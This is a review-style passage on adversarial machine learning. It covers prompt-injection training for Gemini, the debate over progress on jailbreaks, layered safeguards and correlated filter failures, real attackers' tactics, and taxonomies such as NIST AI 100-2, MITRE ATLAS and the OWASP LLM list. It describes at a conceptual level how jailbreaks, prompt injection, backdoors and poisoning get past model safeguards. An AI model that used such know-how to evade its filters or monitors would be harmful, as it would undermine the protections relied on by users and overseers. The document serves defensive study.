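Commercial developers also use adversarial training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google generated prompt injections automatically and trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them. Google kept the training responses close to the model's usual output to protect quality, and treated the training as one safeguard among several.

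### The warning about another lost decade

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (February 2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued that the problems in newer research on language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They argued that the field had moved on to these problems before solving the easy one. After ten years, image classifiers still could not withstand small changes to an image within a fixed size limit.

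Attacks are defined more loosely for language models than for image classifiers, because harm has no formal meaning and there is no set limit on how much an attacker can change the input. Automatic search works poorly on text and the best attacks often come from people, so a defender can't simply run a strong attack during training or testing. No one can prove that a defence works without a precise definition of what it should prevent.

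Evaluation is less reliable because researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge can be wrong, and an attack that fools the model may fool the judge as well. A defence could also get a perfect score by using the same judge as its filter and blocking every answer it labels harmful. Companies also update commercial models without notice, so nobody can repeat an earlier test.

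The paper develops these claims in six case studies.

| Problem | Earlier version | What changed with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Make a classifier give a wrong label | No agreed definition of harm and no limit on the input |
| Models that resist harmful fine-tuning | Attacker changes only the input | Attacker can also change the weights |
| Poisoning and backdoors | A trigger produces a wrong label | Attacks aim at vague behaviours, and one training run can cost millions of dollars |
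| Prompt injection | Small changes to one input | Tests need a realistic agent with tools, and attacks are mostly handmade |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a text was in the training data) | Retrain without the text and compare | A model can know the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews alone |
| Unlearning | Remove the influence of one example | Remove a whole topic, such as bioweapons, but keep biology |

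Prompt injection fits the argument least well, as Rando and colleagues partly concede. The attacker's goal is often concrete, such as making an agent send an email, and a tester can check whether the attack succeeded.

They warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. A later version of their paper has the blunter title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. Papers that expose vulnerabilities can address an ill-defined problem if the danger is clear, but those that aim to advance understanding need narrow problems with a definite answer.

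Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions and suggest a problem in which a developer trains a model to reveal a key only in response to one secret input, and attackers try to get the key. Success is unmistakable, and everyone knows in advance that a successful input exists.

Later evidence supports the complaint about evaluation. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) found bugs in widely used parts of testing software, such as the code that formats conversations, and fixing these bugs raised measured attack success by up to 28%.

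### The case for realistic problems and layered safeguards

Critics of this view reply that small-norm robustness was always a stand-in for security, which researchers are finally studying directly. This argument predates chatbots. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asked anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons to describe at least one realistic situation in which those rules apply. Apruzzese and colleagues put the complaint as "Real attackers don't compute gradients", which *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that the system around a model can often contain the risk even if the model is easy to fool.

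Defenders of a language model can also use a second model to read its answers and block harmful ones before the user sees them. Image classifiers did not offer this opportunity, because a label such as "gibbon" contains nothing to inspect. Schwinn and colleagues list this defence among the best arguments against their own position.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters of this kind on inputs and outputs. The company offered rewards for a universal jailbreak that would obtain detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters withstood such jailbreaks for an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Government institutes in the UK and the US helped test versions of the successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which adds detectors that use the model's internal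 activations.

*AI Security Leaderboard*, an outside comparison published by Timm, Struppek and colleagues in July 2026, found large differences between companies. They tested four leading models with combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques, and called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

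| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, out of 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

This is good evidence that safeguards can greatly increase the effort known attacks require, so it goes too far to say that practical security has made no progress. Timm and colleagues recommend separate filters for inputs, reasoning and outputs, so that one can catch what another misses.

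The zeros are much weaker evidence about the worst case. The test excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which have broken many image defences. Its techniques can also be combined in more than 100 million ways. If 0.3% of those combinations worked, there would be some 300,000 successful ones, yet 1,000 random trials would still find none about 5% of the time. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but argue that worst-case security has barely improved. They also object that complex, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

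The benefit of layers depends on whether they fail on different inputs. If two filters let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures on the same inputs, the share that passes both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two independent filters that each let through 10% would together let through 1%. If the two had a correlation of 0.5, they would together let through 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09).

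In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven safeguards separately and compared which harmful requests got through each one. The results of two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a measurably different correlation. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easy to get answered under any of the safeguards.

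In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, most of the protection came from one safeguard, a classifier that reads prompts and answers. It cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards had no clear effect. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search effort still got past the classifier 19% of the time. Together, the safeguards also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% the researchers had predicted from testing each one alone. Their main target was an older, weakly protected open model, so these figures do not carry over to commercial systems.

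## How the literature grew and what its critics say

In 2017, Biggio and Roli noted that researchers had posted more than 150 papers on adversarial examples in two years to arXiv, where most machine learning papers first appear. Nicholas Carlini, who broke many of the defences described earlier, kept a running list of them. In a reading guide for beginners (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019, he put the list at more than 1,000 papers. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list stopped in September 2025 at 13,697 entries. A research group at Waseda has continued it and had brought the total to 16,503 by 1 September 2026.

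| Period | New papers | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to late 2017 | over 150 | 0.2 |
| November 2019 to September 2025 | up to 12,700 | 6 |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | 2,806 | 8 |

### What the lists count

The rise from six papers a day to eight may come from a change of method. Carlini listed any paper that was mainly about adversarial examples or used them extensively, without judging its quality. Lorenz (2024) keeps a parallel list under the same rule and warns that he cannot guarantee it is complete.

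Waseda University's continuation uses a program trained on Carlini's list. The program scores each paper on its words, giving rare words more weight, and the continuation includes every paper that scores at least 40%. In a test, the program ranked a paper from Carlini's list above one from outside it about 99.8% of the time. A good ranking does not determine where the cut-off should be, however. A cut-off of 50% would have removed 55 of the 226 papers listed for August 2026, or about a quarter. Those 55 include a study of Spectre, a security flaw in computer processors, and a game-theory paper on dividing up defensive resources, neither of which is obviously about adversarial examples. Cutting the whole year's count by the same proportion would bring the average back to about six papers a day.

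Other counts differ because they define the subject differently. For their benchmark of AI agents, Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of arXiv papers with a naive Bayes classifier and found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. They then used a language model to pick out 1,652 possible defences, accepting false positives at this stage to avoid missing defences.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Research Almanac* covers English-language articles on all of adversarial machine learning. It lists 8,984 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author in China, or 27% of the total, which implies about 33,000 articles overall. That is more than twice as many as Carlini's list contains, over a shorter period.

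### New subjects and new countries

According to the Almanac, output rose by 105% in China and 395% in India between 2019 and 2024 but fell by 9% in the United States. Nine of the ten most productive institutions are in China and the other is in Singapore. Articles with American authors average 43 citations, compared with 26 for those with Chinese authors. Among companies, Microsoft published the most, with 140 articles.

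The subjects have broadened well beyond altered photographs. About 30 of the titles on Waseda's list for August 2026 mention poisoning or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. Another 23 or so mention jailbreaks or prompt injection. Others concern clothing that hides people from thermal cameras, printed instructions that hijack robots, and false memories planted in AI agents. Several backdoor papers score above 90%, which suggests that Carlini's list already contained many papers on backdoors.

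Yearly output of research on attacks against models that use tables of data levelled off after 2021, according to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*. This 2025 review found 53 publications in 46 venues and suggests that interest in generative AI may have drawn researchers away.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) reports that attack papers have outnumbered defence papers since about 2016, with the widest gap in 2021. Its figures come from studies cited in surveys of security research, so they miss recent work that no survey has covered yet. For this reason, the paper cautions that the narrower gap after 2022 may not be a real change.

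### What made the papers easy to write

Apart from its main idea, a new paper could reuse almost everything from earlier work. The datasets were free, the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 was usually 8/255, and the result was a single percentage that readers could compare with earlier ones. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a 2018 critique by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, takes the number of papers on norm budgets as evidence that measurable rules encourage follow-up work.

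Free software removed much of the programming needed to run attacks. CleverHans appeared in 2016, Foolbox in 2017 and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in 2018, all with ready-made attacks. A code sample in *awesome adversarial machine learning*, an online comparison of such tools, uses Foolbox to run FGSM at eight perturbation budgets in five lines. These tools also made it easy to publish a defence after testing it only against standard attacks, and many of the failed defences were published this way.

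Competitions gave researchers another reason to work on the subject. Google Brain organised one for the 2017 NIPS conference, with separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Mądry's group published its trained networks the same year and invited others to break them.

Governments paid for some of the work. DARPA (2019), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. It justified the programme with the example of an altered stop sign that a model read as a 45 mph speed limit. The programme's call for proposals asked for theory, algorithms and ways to evaluate defences. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team under a four-year, multimillion-dollar contract.

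GARD also produced shared tools, including Armory, a testbed for running defences repeatedly against a range of attacks (DARPA, 2021). Armory relies heavily on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which the programme was also extending. By the time GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* still described existing defences as brittle because of weak testing and a focus on individual attacks.

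The founding papers became some of the most cited in machine learning. Google Scholar lists well over 10,000 citations each for the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues and the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. The 2013 paper was runner-up for ICLR's first Test of Time award, behind the paper that introduced the variational autoencoder, a method for generating data. In 2022 the conference ICML gave its Test of Time award to a 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov on poisoning support vector machines, which came from the older security tradition.

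### The search for an attacker who needs an invisible change

Many of these papers present small perturbations as a security threat. Gilmer, Goodfellow and their co-authors looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep a change invisible, but found no compelling example. Yet well over fifty defence papers assumed nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a norm budget.

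Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but can crop the picture or add a strange border because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can write a new message from scratch. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

Gilmer and colleagues also rejected the stop sign as an example. An attacker who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind can blow them down.

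Critics also object that a defence can make some attacks easier. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered images, compared with 4.8% for a network with ordinary training. On average, the attacker would need about 8 images to fool the PGD-trained network and 21 to fool the ordinary one. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that recognises hot dogs, had fooled it in much the same way, with pictures that included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

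Visible changes also defeated the strongest defence of the time. Gilmer and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 0% by altering only the background around each digit. They also drew straight lines at random angles across the images, without using any knowledge of the network. Half the time, the lines fooled the network within six attempts. A person could still read the digits in both cases.

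Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about the test set attack and explained why in a separate passage of the paper. He argued that a random sample of images shows how often a model errs in ordinary use, but that an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. FGSM finds such errors reliably in undefended networks. He proposed choosing between models based on how often attackers are likely to be present.

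The two CIFAR-10 networks show how this works. Let p be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, and suppose that the ordinary network gets all of those wrong. Mądry and colleagues' network gets 45.8% of them right under the strongest PGD attack in their paper. The two networks are equally accurate when

95.2(1 − p) = 87.3(1 − p) + 45.8p

which gives p = 0.147. The robust network is the better choice only if attackers alter more than about 15% of inputs, assuming that every mistake costs the same. The critique includes a similar comparison for another defended model, where the threshold was 7.1%. For a photo app, either figure would be absurdly high. A system that guards something valuable might exceed both, and there a mistake under attack may cost far more than an ordinary one.

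### What real attackers do

Criminals were evading classifiers long before these debates. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005 to get past filters that read only text. Filters then started to extract text from images, so spammers added random noise to make the text harder to read. Gilmer and colleagues cite people who hid pirated films inside 360-degree videos to escape YouTube's copyright checks.

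Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for more systematic evidence, first by searching a public database of over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then examined the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, for instance to recognise company logos, and sends pages it cannot classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022 it sent them 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most commonly targeted websites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

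Simple tricks could explain all 100 phishing pages, and some pages used more than one. The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other content on 20, and left out the name on 16. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove how anyone made a given page. A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about. A successful gradient attack could make the detector confident that a page was harmless, and no analyst would then see the page. Biggio and colleagues designed their 2013 attack to produce this kind of confident mistake. The study by Apruzzese and colleagues is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and often work, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are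 rare.

Facebook's spam defences show another obstacle to the attacks in research papers. The content classifier is the last of four layers, after three that check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from a model's scores, used up to 384,000 queries for one image, and the first layer is meant to stop automated queries of this kind. A blocked spammer also doesn't learn which layer was responsible.

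Counting queries can also be misleading. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on every page against every detector.

| Final rank | Queries | What is known about the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two experts, finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | No published method |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
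| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winning team used the fewest queries but was the last of the four to finish. It had planned to copy the detectors with surrogate models, but switched to carefully editing the pages' code by hand after seeing how few queries the team then in the lead was using. The third or fourth team's method might well have taken a criminal less effort.

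Apruzzese and colleagues compared this evidence with all 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% used image data, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% included experiments on a real system, and 27% did not mention costs.

Companies were not very worried either. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several studies:

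- In 2020, Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies. Most did not know how to respond to attacks on their models, and poisoning was their main concern.
- In 2021, Sun and colleagues reported that 41% of the mobile apps with machine learning that they studied did nothing to protect their models.
- In 2022, Bieringer and colleagues found that most of the developers they interviewed did not understand the subject well enough to secure a system, though a third felt insecure about it.
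- In the same year, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?"

These answers measure priorities and awareness rather than actual risk, since people who do not understand an attack are unlikely to notice one. They also predate the wide use of chatbots, which let the public attack a model directly by typing. Jailbreaks fit the critics' description of real attacks well, because people found many of them by trial and error and did not need to hide what they were doing.

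### Test problems and worst cases

One reply to the critics is that small perturbations were not meant as a realistic threat. According to the 2018 critique, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm budget as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. A model that changes its answer after an invisible change to the input has a fault worth understanding, even if no attacker exploits it. Rando and colleagues made a related complaint in 2025, that researchers had moved on to language models without solving the simpler problem.

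Gilmer and colleagues accept this as a reason for basic research but doubt that solutions carry over. The best defences were trained on the same kind of change they were tested on, and they often failed on other kinds. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post that largely sides with them, adds that the toy problem is also hard to evaluate, since later attacks had already overturned the claims made for 18 defences.

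Later results only partly support the hope that robustness to one kind of attack would extend to others. It can carry over from one norm to another, as it did in Wang's ImageNet model, but no defence against pixel changes has solved jailbreaks.

The critics' demand that researchers be honest about their motives has been easier to accept. *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that researchers may see small perturbations as a research problem but write about security because they think reviewers expect it. Gilmer and colleagues also asked researchers to separate the research problem from security. They recommended presenting the work as a contribution to machine learning in general, since errors are worth removing however they are found, in a conclusion reprinted in Boing Boing's *hot dog or not* (2019).

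The other main reply is that worst-case testing is normal practice in security. A designer who waits for attacks and then responds can't stop one that nobody has seen before. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend that designers model the attacker, simulate attacks and prepare countermeasures before deploying a system. Giving the simulated attacker full knowledge of the system shows how much damage is possible, even if few real attackers know so much.

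Apruzzese and colleagues agree that researchers may assume such an attacker. Their objection is about which defences companies should buy. Suppose a successful attack would cost a company $1 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected annual loss is $10,000, so a defence that costs $50,000 a year is not worth buying. If the chance rises to 10%, the expected loss is $100,000 and the same defence is worth buying.

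That chance depends on how much skill and time an attack takes, and both have fallen since 2022. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that year that building a tool to produce many varied attacks without a recognisable pattern took more work than computing an adversarial example. AI agents can now do much of that programming. In March 2025, the best agent that Carlini and colleagues tested broke 21% of the real defences in their benchmark, work that had previously taken an expert. Attackers may soon use such software without knowing how to compute a gradient themselves.

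## Taxonomies of attacks and defences, 2006 to 2026

The literature is too large for most people to read, and researchers use different names for the same attack. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GCG, a well-known attack that adds a computed string of tokens to a harmful request, appears under 29 names across 376 papers. A taxonomy groups attacks by features that matter to a defender, such as what the attacker can change. Researchers can then tell whether two papers describe the same kind of attack, and a company can check which kinds its defences do not cover.

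### Three axes from 2006

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along three axes in 2006, and many later schemes build on them:

- Influence: a causative attack interferes with training, while an exploratory attack works on the finished model.
- Security violation: an integrity attack lets a harmful input pass as harmless, while an availability attack causes so many errors or delays that legitimate users can no longer rely on the system.
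- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns particular inputs or a particular victim, while an indiscriminate attack accepts any.

Each axis has two values, which makes eight kinds of attack. The table gives an example of each for a spam filter.

| | Causative | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity, targeted | Teach the filter to accept one planned advert | Add words to one planned advert until it gets through |
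| Integrity, indiscriminate | Teach the filter to accept spam in general | Look for any spam message that gets through |
| Availability, targeted | Teach the filter to block one competitor's mail | Send messages that slow the filter down for one user |
| Availability, indiscriminate | Teach the filter that ordinary words are signs of spam | Send messages that slow the filter down for everyone |

Nelson and colleagues carried out the attack at the bottom left in 2008. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Nelson's group put long runs of ordinary words into messages that the filter would learn from as examples of spam, and the filter then blocked more legitimate mail.

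The three axes leave out the attacker's knowledge. A spammer who has the filter's weights and one who can only send test messages fall into the same category, although Lowd and Meek's attacker needed thousands of messages to learn what the first spammer could read from the weights.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

Biggio and Roli grouped these axes under the attacker's goal and capability, and added a third heading for the attacker's knowledge. The goal covers specificity and the security violation, with privacy added as a third kind of violation. Capability covers influence and any limits on how the attacker can change the data, such as the need to keep malware working.

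The attacker's knowledge has four parts: the training data D, the features X, the learning algorithm f and the trained weights w. A hat over a symbol marks a part that the attacker has to approximate.

| Setting | Attacker's knowledge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | D, X, f, w | A tester with full access |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | D̂, X, f, ŵ | An attacker who knows a PDF detector's features and type of classifier, but collects their own files |
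| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | D̂, X, f̂, ŵ | The same attacker without the type of classifier |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ | An attacker who can only query the model |

Biggio and Roli argue that "zero knowledge" should not be taken literally. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what kind of images it was trained on. A malware author has to know at least whether a detector analyses a program's code or its behaviour when run, because adding code that never executes has no effect on a detector that analyses only behaviour.

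Crossing the attacker's goal with the attacker's influence gives a grid of attacks. The table fills it with attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe.

| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls only inputs to the finished model | Evasion | Inputs that make the model use far more time and energy | Copying the model, or finding out whether a record was in the training data |
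| Attacker also controls training data | Backdoors and targeted poisoning | Poisoning that raises the error rate on all inputs | Poisoning that makes it easier to infer facts about the training set |

Biggio and Roli also separated two meanings of "targeted". In the tradition that began with Barreno and colleagues, the word describes whose inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. Carlini and Wagner, like most researchers on deep networks, use it for attacks meant to produce one chosen wrong answer. Biggio and Roli call this second property error specificity and classify it as either specific or generic.

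The same attack can be targeted under one usage and not under the other. Suppose a thief wants a face recognition system to misread only the thief's own face, and doesn't care whose name comes up. Biggio and Roli would call this a targeted attack with a generic error, but Carlini and Wagner would call it untargeted. If an attacker wants every photograph labelled "ostrich", Biggio and Roli would call the attack indiscriminate, with a specific error, while Carlini and Wagner would call it targeted.

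Vassilev and colleagues set out to standardise the field's terms, but they use "targeted" in two senses. The attacker aims for a chosen class in a targeted evasion attack and at a few chosen inputs in a targeted poisoning attack.

### NIST AI 100-2

The 2025 edition of Vassilev and colleagues' guide, NIST AI 100-2, is the most detailed of the general schemes. It first divides AI systems into predictive ones, such as classifiers, and generative ones, such as chatbots. Within each type, it classifies attacks by stage of the life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

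The stage of an attack is either training or deployment. For generative systems, training often involves several organisations, because one company trains a general model and others adapt it. Each may collect data from sources that an attacker can tamper with. For example, an attacker might buy an expired web domain that a public training set still links to and replace the content hosted there.

Attackers may target the availability, integrity or privacy of both types of system. With generative systems, they may also aim for misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a model's output. The table condenses the guide's index of attacks. Clean-label attacks change training examples but not their labels.

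| Heading | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data, clean-label and model poisoning; energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity | Evasion; black-box evasion; targeted, clean-label, backdoor and model poisoning | Data, targeted and backdoor poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection; misaligned outputs |
| Privacy | Model extraction; data reconstruction; membership inference; property inference | Direct and indirect prompt injection; backdoors; membership inference; extraction of prompts and data; leaks from users and connected resources |
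| Misuse | None | Direct prompt injection, including jailbreaks |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

Six attacker capabilities matter for predictive systems: control of the training data, test data, labels, model and source code, and the ability to send queries. A backdoor attack usually needs control of both training and test data, because the attacker has to plant the trigger and later show it to the model. Four capabilities matter for generative systems: control of the training data, control of the model, the ability to send queries, and resource control, which means being able to change a document or web page that the model will read. Indirect prompt injection depends on resource control.

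The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box through grey-box to black-box. In the guide, a white-box attacker knows the weights, the training data and any defences, so an adaptive attack counts as a kind of white-box attack.

The index mixes these dimensions. Supply chain attacks have their own heading among the goals, though a supply chain is a route into a system, not a goal. Black-box evasion has a separate number from evasion, though they differ only in what the attacker knows, and grey-box evasion has no number. Clean-label poisoning has the same number under two goals, and model poisoning has three numbers. Anyone who counts attacks by these numbers will therefore count some more than once and merge others.

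Vassilev and colleagues pair the attacks with mitigations and are frank about the limits.

| Attack | Main mitigations | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Adversarial training, randomized smoothing, formal verification | Lower accuracy or high computing cost |
| Poisoning that degrades the whole model | Cleaning the data, robust training methods | The damage is easy to notice, but often only after training |
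| Targeted poisoning | Access controls, records of where data came from, differential privacy | Impossibility result for attacks on whole subgroups; possible loss of accuracy |
| Backdoors | Cleaning the data, reconstructing the trigger, inspecting the model | Many methods assume a fixed trigger; one requires training thousands of extra models |
| Privacy attacks | Differential privacy, limits on queries | Differential privacy does not stop anyone copying the model |
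| Direct prompt injection | Safety training, filters, monitoring | Filters may fail on the same inputs as the model |
| Indirect prompt injection | Training models to rank instructions by source, removing instructions from outside data | No full protection |

Differential privacy adds randomness so that the result depends little on any one person's record. In the basic definition, adding or removing one record can make any given result at most e^ε times as likely. (This ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget.) With ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.11. The 2020 US Census used ε = 19.61, which gives a factor of about 330 million, so the formal guarantee is very weak. Actual leakage may be far lower, because the theory assumes the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring leakage by attacking the system.

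Vassilev and colleagues had published the previous edition, dated 2023, in January 2024. Researchers from the British and American government AI institutes joined the original four authors for the 2025 edition. The 2023 edition called the fourth goal of attacks on generative systems "abuse", which meant using indirect prompt injection to turn a system to the attacker's own ends. The 2025 edition replaced this with "misuse" and added the numbered index and a section on agents. NIST issued a corrected file in April 2025, and in June it noted an error in the index that it would address in a future revision. The guide's web page lists no later edition.

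### ATLAS and the OWASP list

The NIST guide organises research, but security staff more often need to know what attackers do first and what they do next. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, built ATLAS to meet this need. It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on computer networks. In both, a tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, and a technique is a way to achieve it. ATLAS also lists mitigations and case studies.

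MITRE (2021) took 14 of the 16 tactics in an early version of ATLAS directly from ATT&CK. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that the other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers how much of a model the attacker can reach, from a public query service to the weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as making adversarial examples or training a surrogate model. Most research on evasion therefore fits into one or two steps of an attack as ATLAS describes it.

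The next table shows how ATLAS has grown. The September 2025 figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the November figures from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and the May 2026 figures from CyberDefenders.

| Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
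| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | not given |

MITRE added about as many techniques to ATLAS in the last eight months as in the previous four years. Some of this growth reflects new attacks on AI agents, but MITRE also changed how it works. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases and contributions from 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Published totals also depend on what people count. EC-Council, a training company, gives 170 techniques, which matches the May 2026 figure only if sub-techniques are included.

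Since September 2025, ATLAS has also graded techniques by the evidence for their use. The grade "feasible" means only that a technique has worked in research. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. The filter partly addresses Apruzzese and colleagues' complaint that research attacks differ from what criminals do, because a company can now set aside attacks that nobody has used outside a laboratory.

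Splitting an attack into steps can also show where to stop it. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, onto ATLAS and looked for techniques that attackers used repeatedly. Blocking one of these would interrupt several attacks.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a much shorter list for people who build applications on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order:

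1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Not all of the risks on the list need an attacker. A model can spread misinformation by making an ordinary mistake. Excessive agency means a system can do more than its task requires, which makes any successful attack worse. The list covers only applications of language models, so it leaves out attacks on image classifiers and malware detectors.

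Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026, OWASP (2026) also compared that judgement with thousands of real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the number as 7,714 and reports that the ranking is still based mainly on a vote of experts. The vote and the incidents disagreed in places, and Invicti wrote in its headline that the top risk "almost didn't make it". Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told OWASP that the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency.

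Neither ranking reliably measures danger. Votes reflect what experts worry about, and incident records omit attacks that nobody noticed. A successful prompt injection may leave no trace except an odd answer, so few recorded cases would be weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

### Ways to classify defences

Most defences can be classified by where they act, whether they detect an attack or prevent it from working, and whether their effectiveness has been proved or only tested. The table sorts some well-known defences this way.

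| Defence | Where it acts | Detects or prevents | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Training | Prevents | Tests, since overturned |
| Feinman and colleagues' detector | Outputs over many random runs | Detects | Tests, since overturned |
| Sabre | Input | Prevents | Tests, since overturned |
| PGD adversarial training | Training | Prevents | Tests that have held up |
| Training with interval bounds | Training | Prevents | Proof for each certified input |
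| Randomized smoothing | Input and output | Prevents | Proof with a small chance of error |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Input and output | Detects and blocks | Tests |

The "Support" column is the most informative for a buyer, because defences at every point in a system have failed after doing well in tests, while a correct proof holds for all the changes it covers.

Some defences against poisoning attacks also come with proofs. Vassilev and colleagues list Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and returns the answer with the most votes. Each poisoned example an attacker inserts affects only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. If 100 models split 70 to 30, 19 inserted examples can at most narrow the vote to 51 to 49, which leaves the answer unchanged.

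A detector only has to raise an alarm, not classify altered inputs correctly, but Florian Tramèr proved that the two tasks are closer in difficulty than they seem. Any detector that works against changes up to a given size could be turned into a classifier that resists changes up to half that size, although the conversion would take too much computation to be practical. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that detection is not an easier alternative to robust classification. A report of a near-perfect detector deserves as much suspicion as a report of a near-perfect robust classifier.

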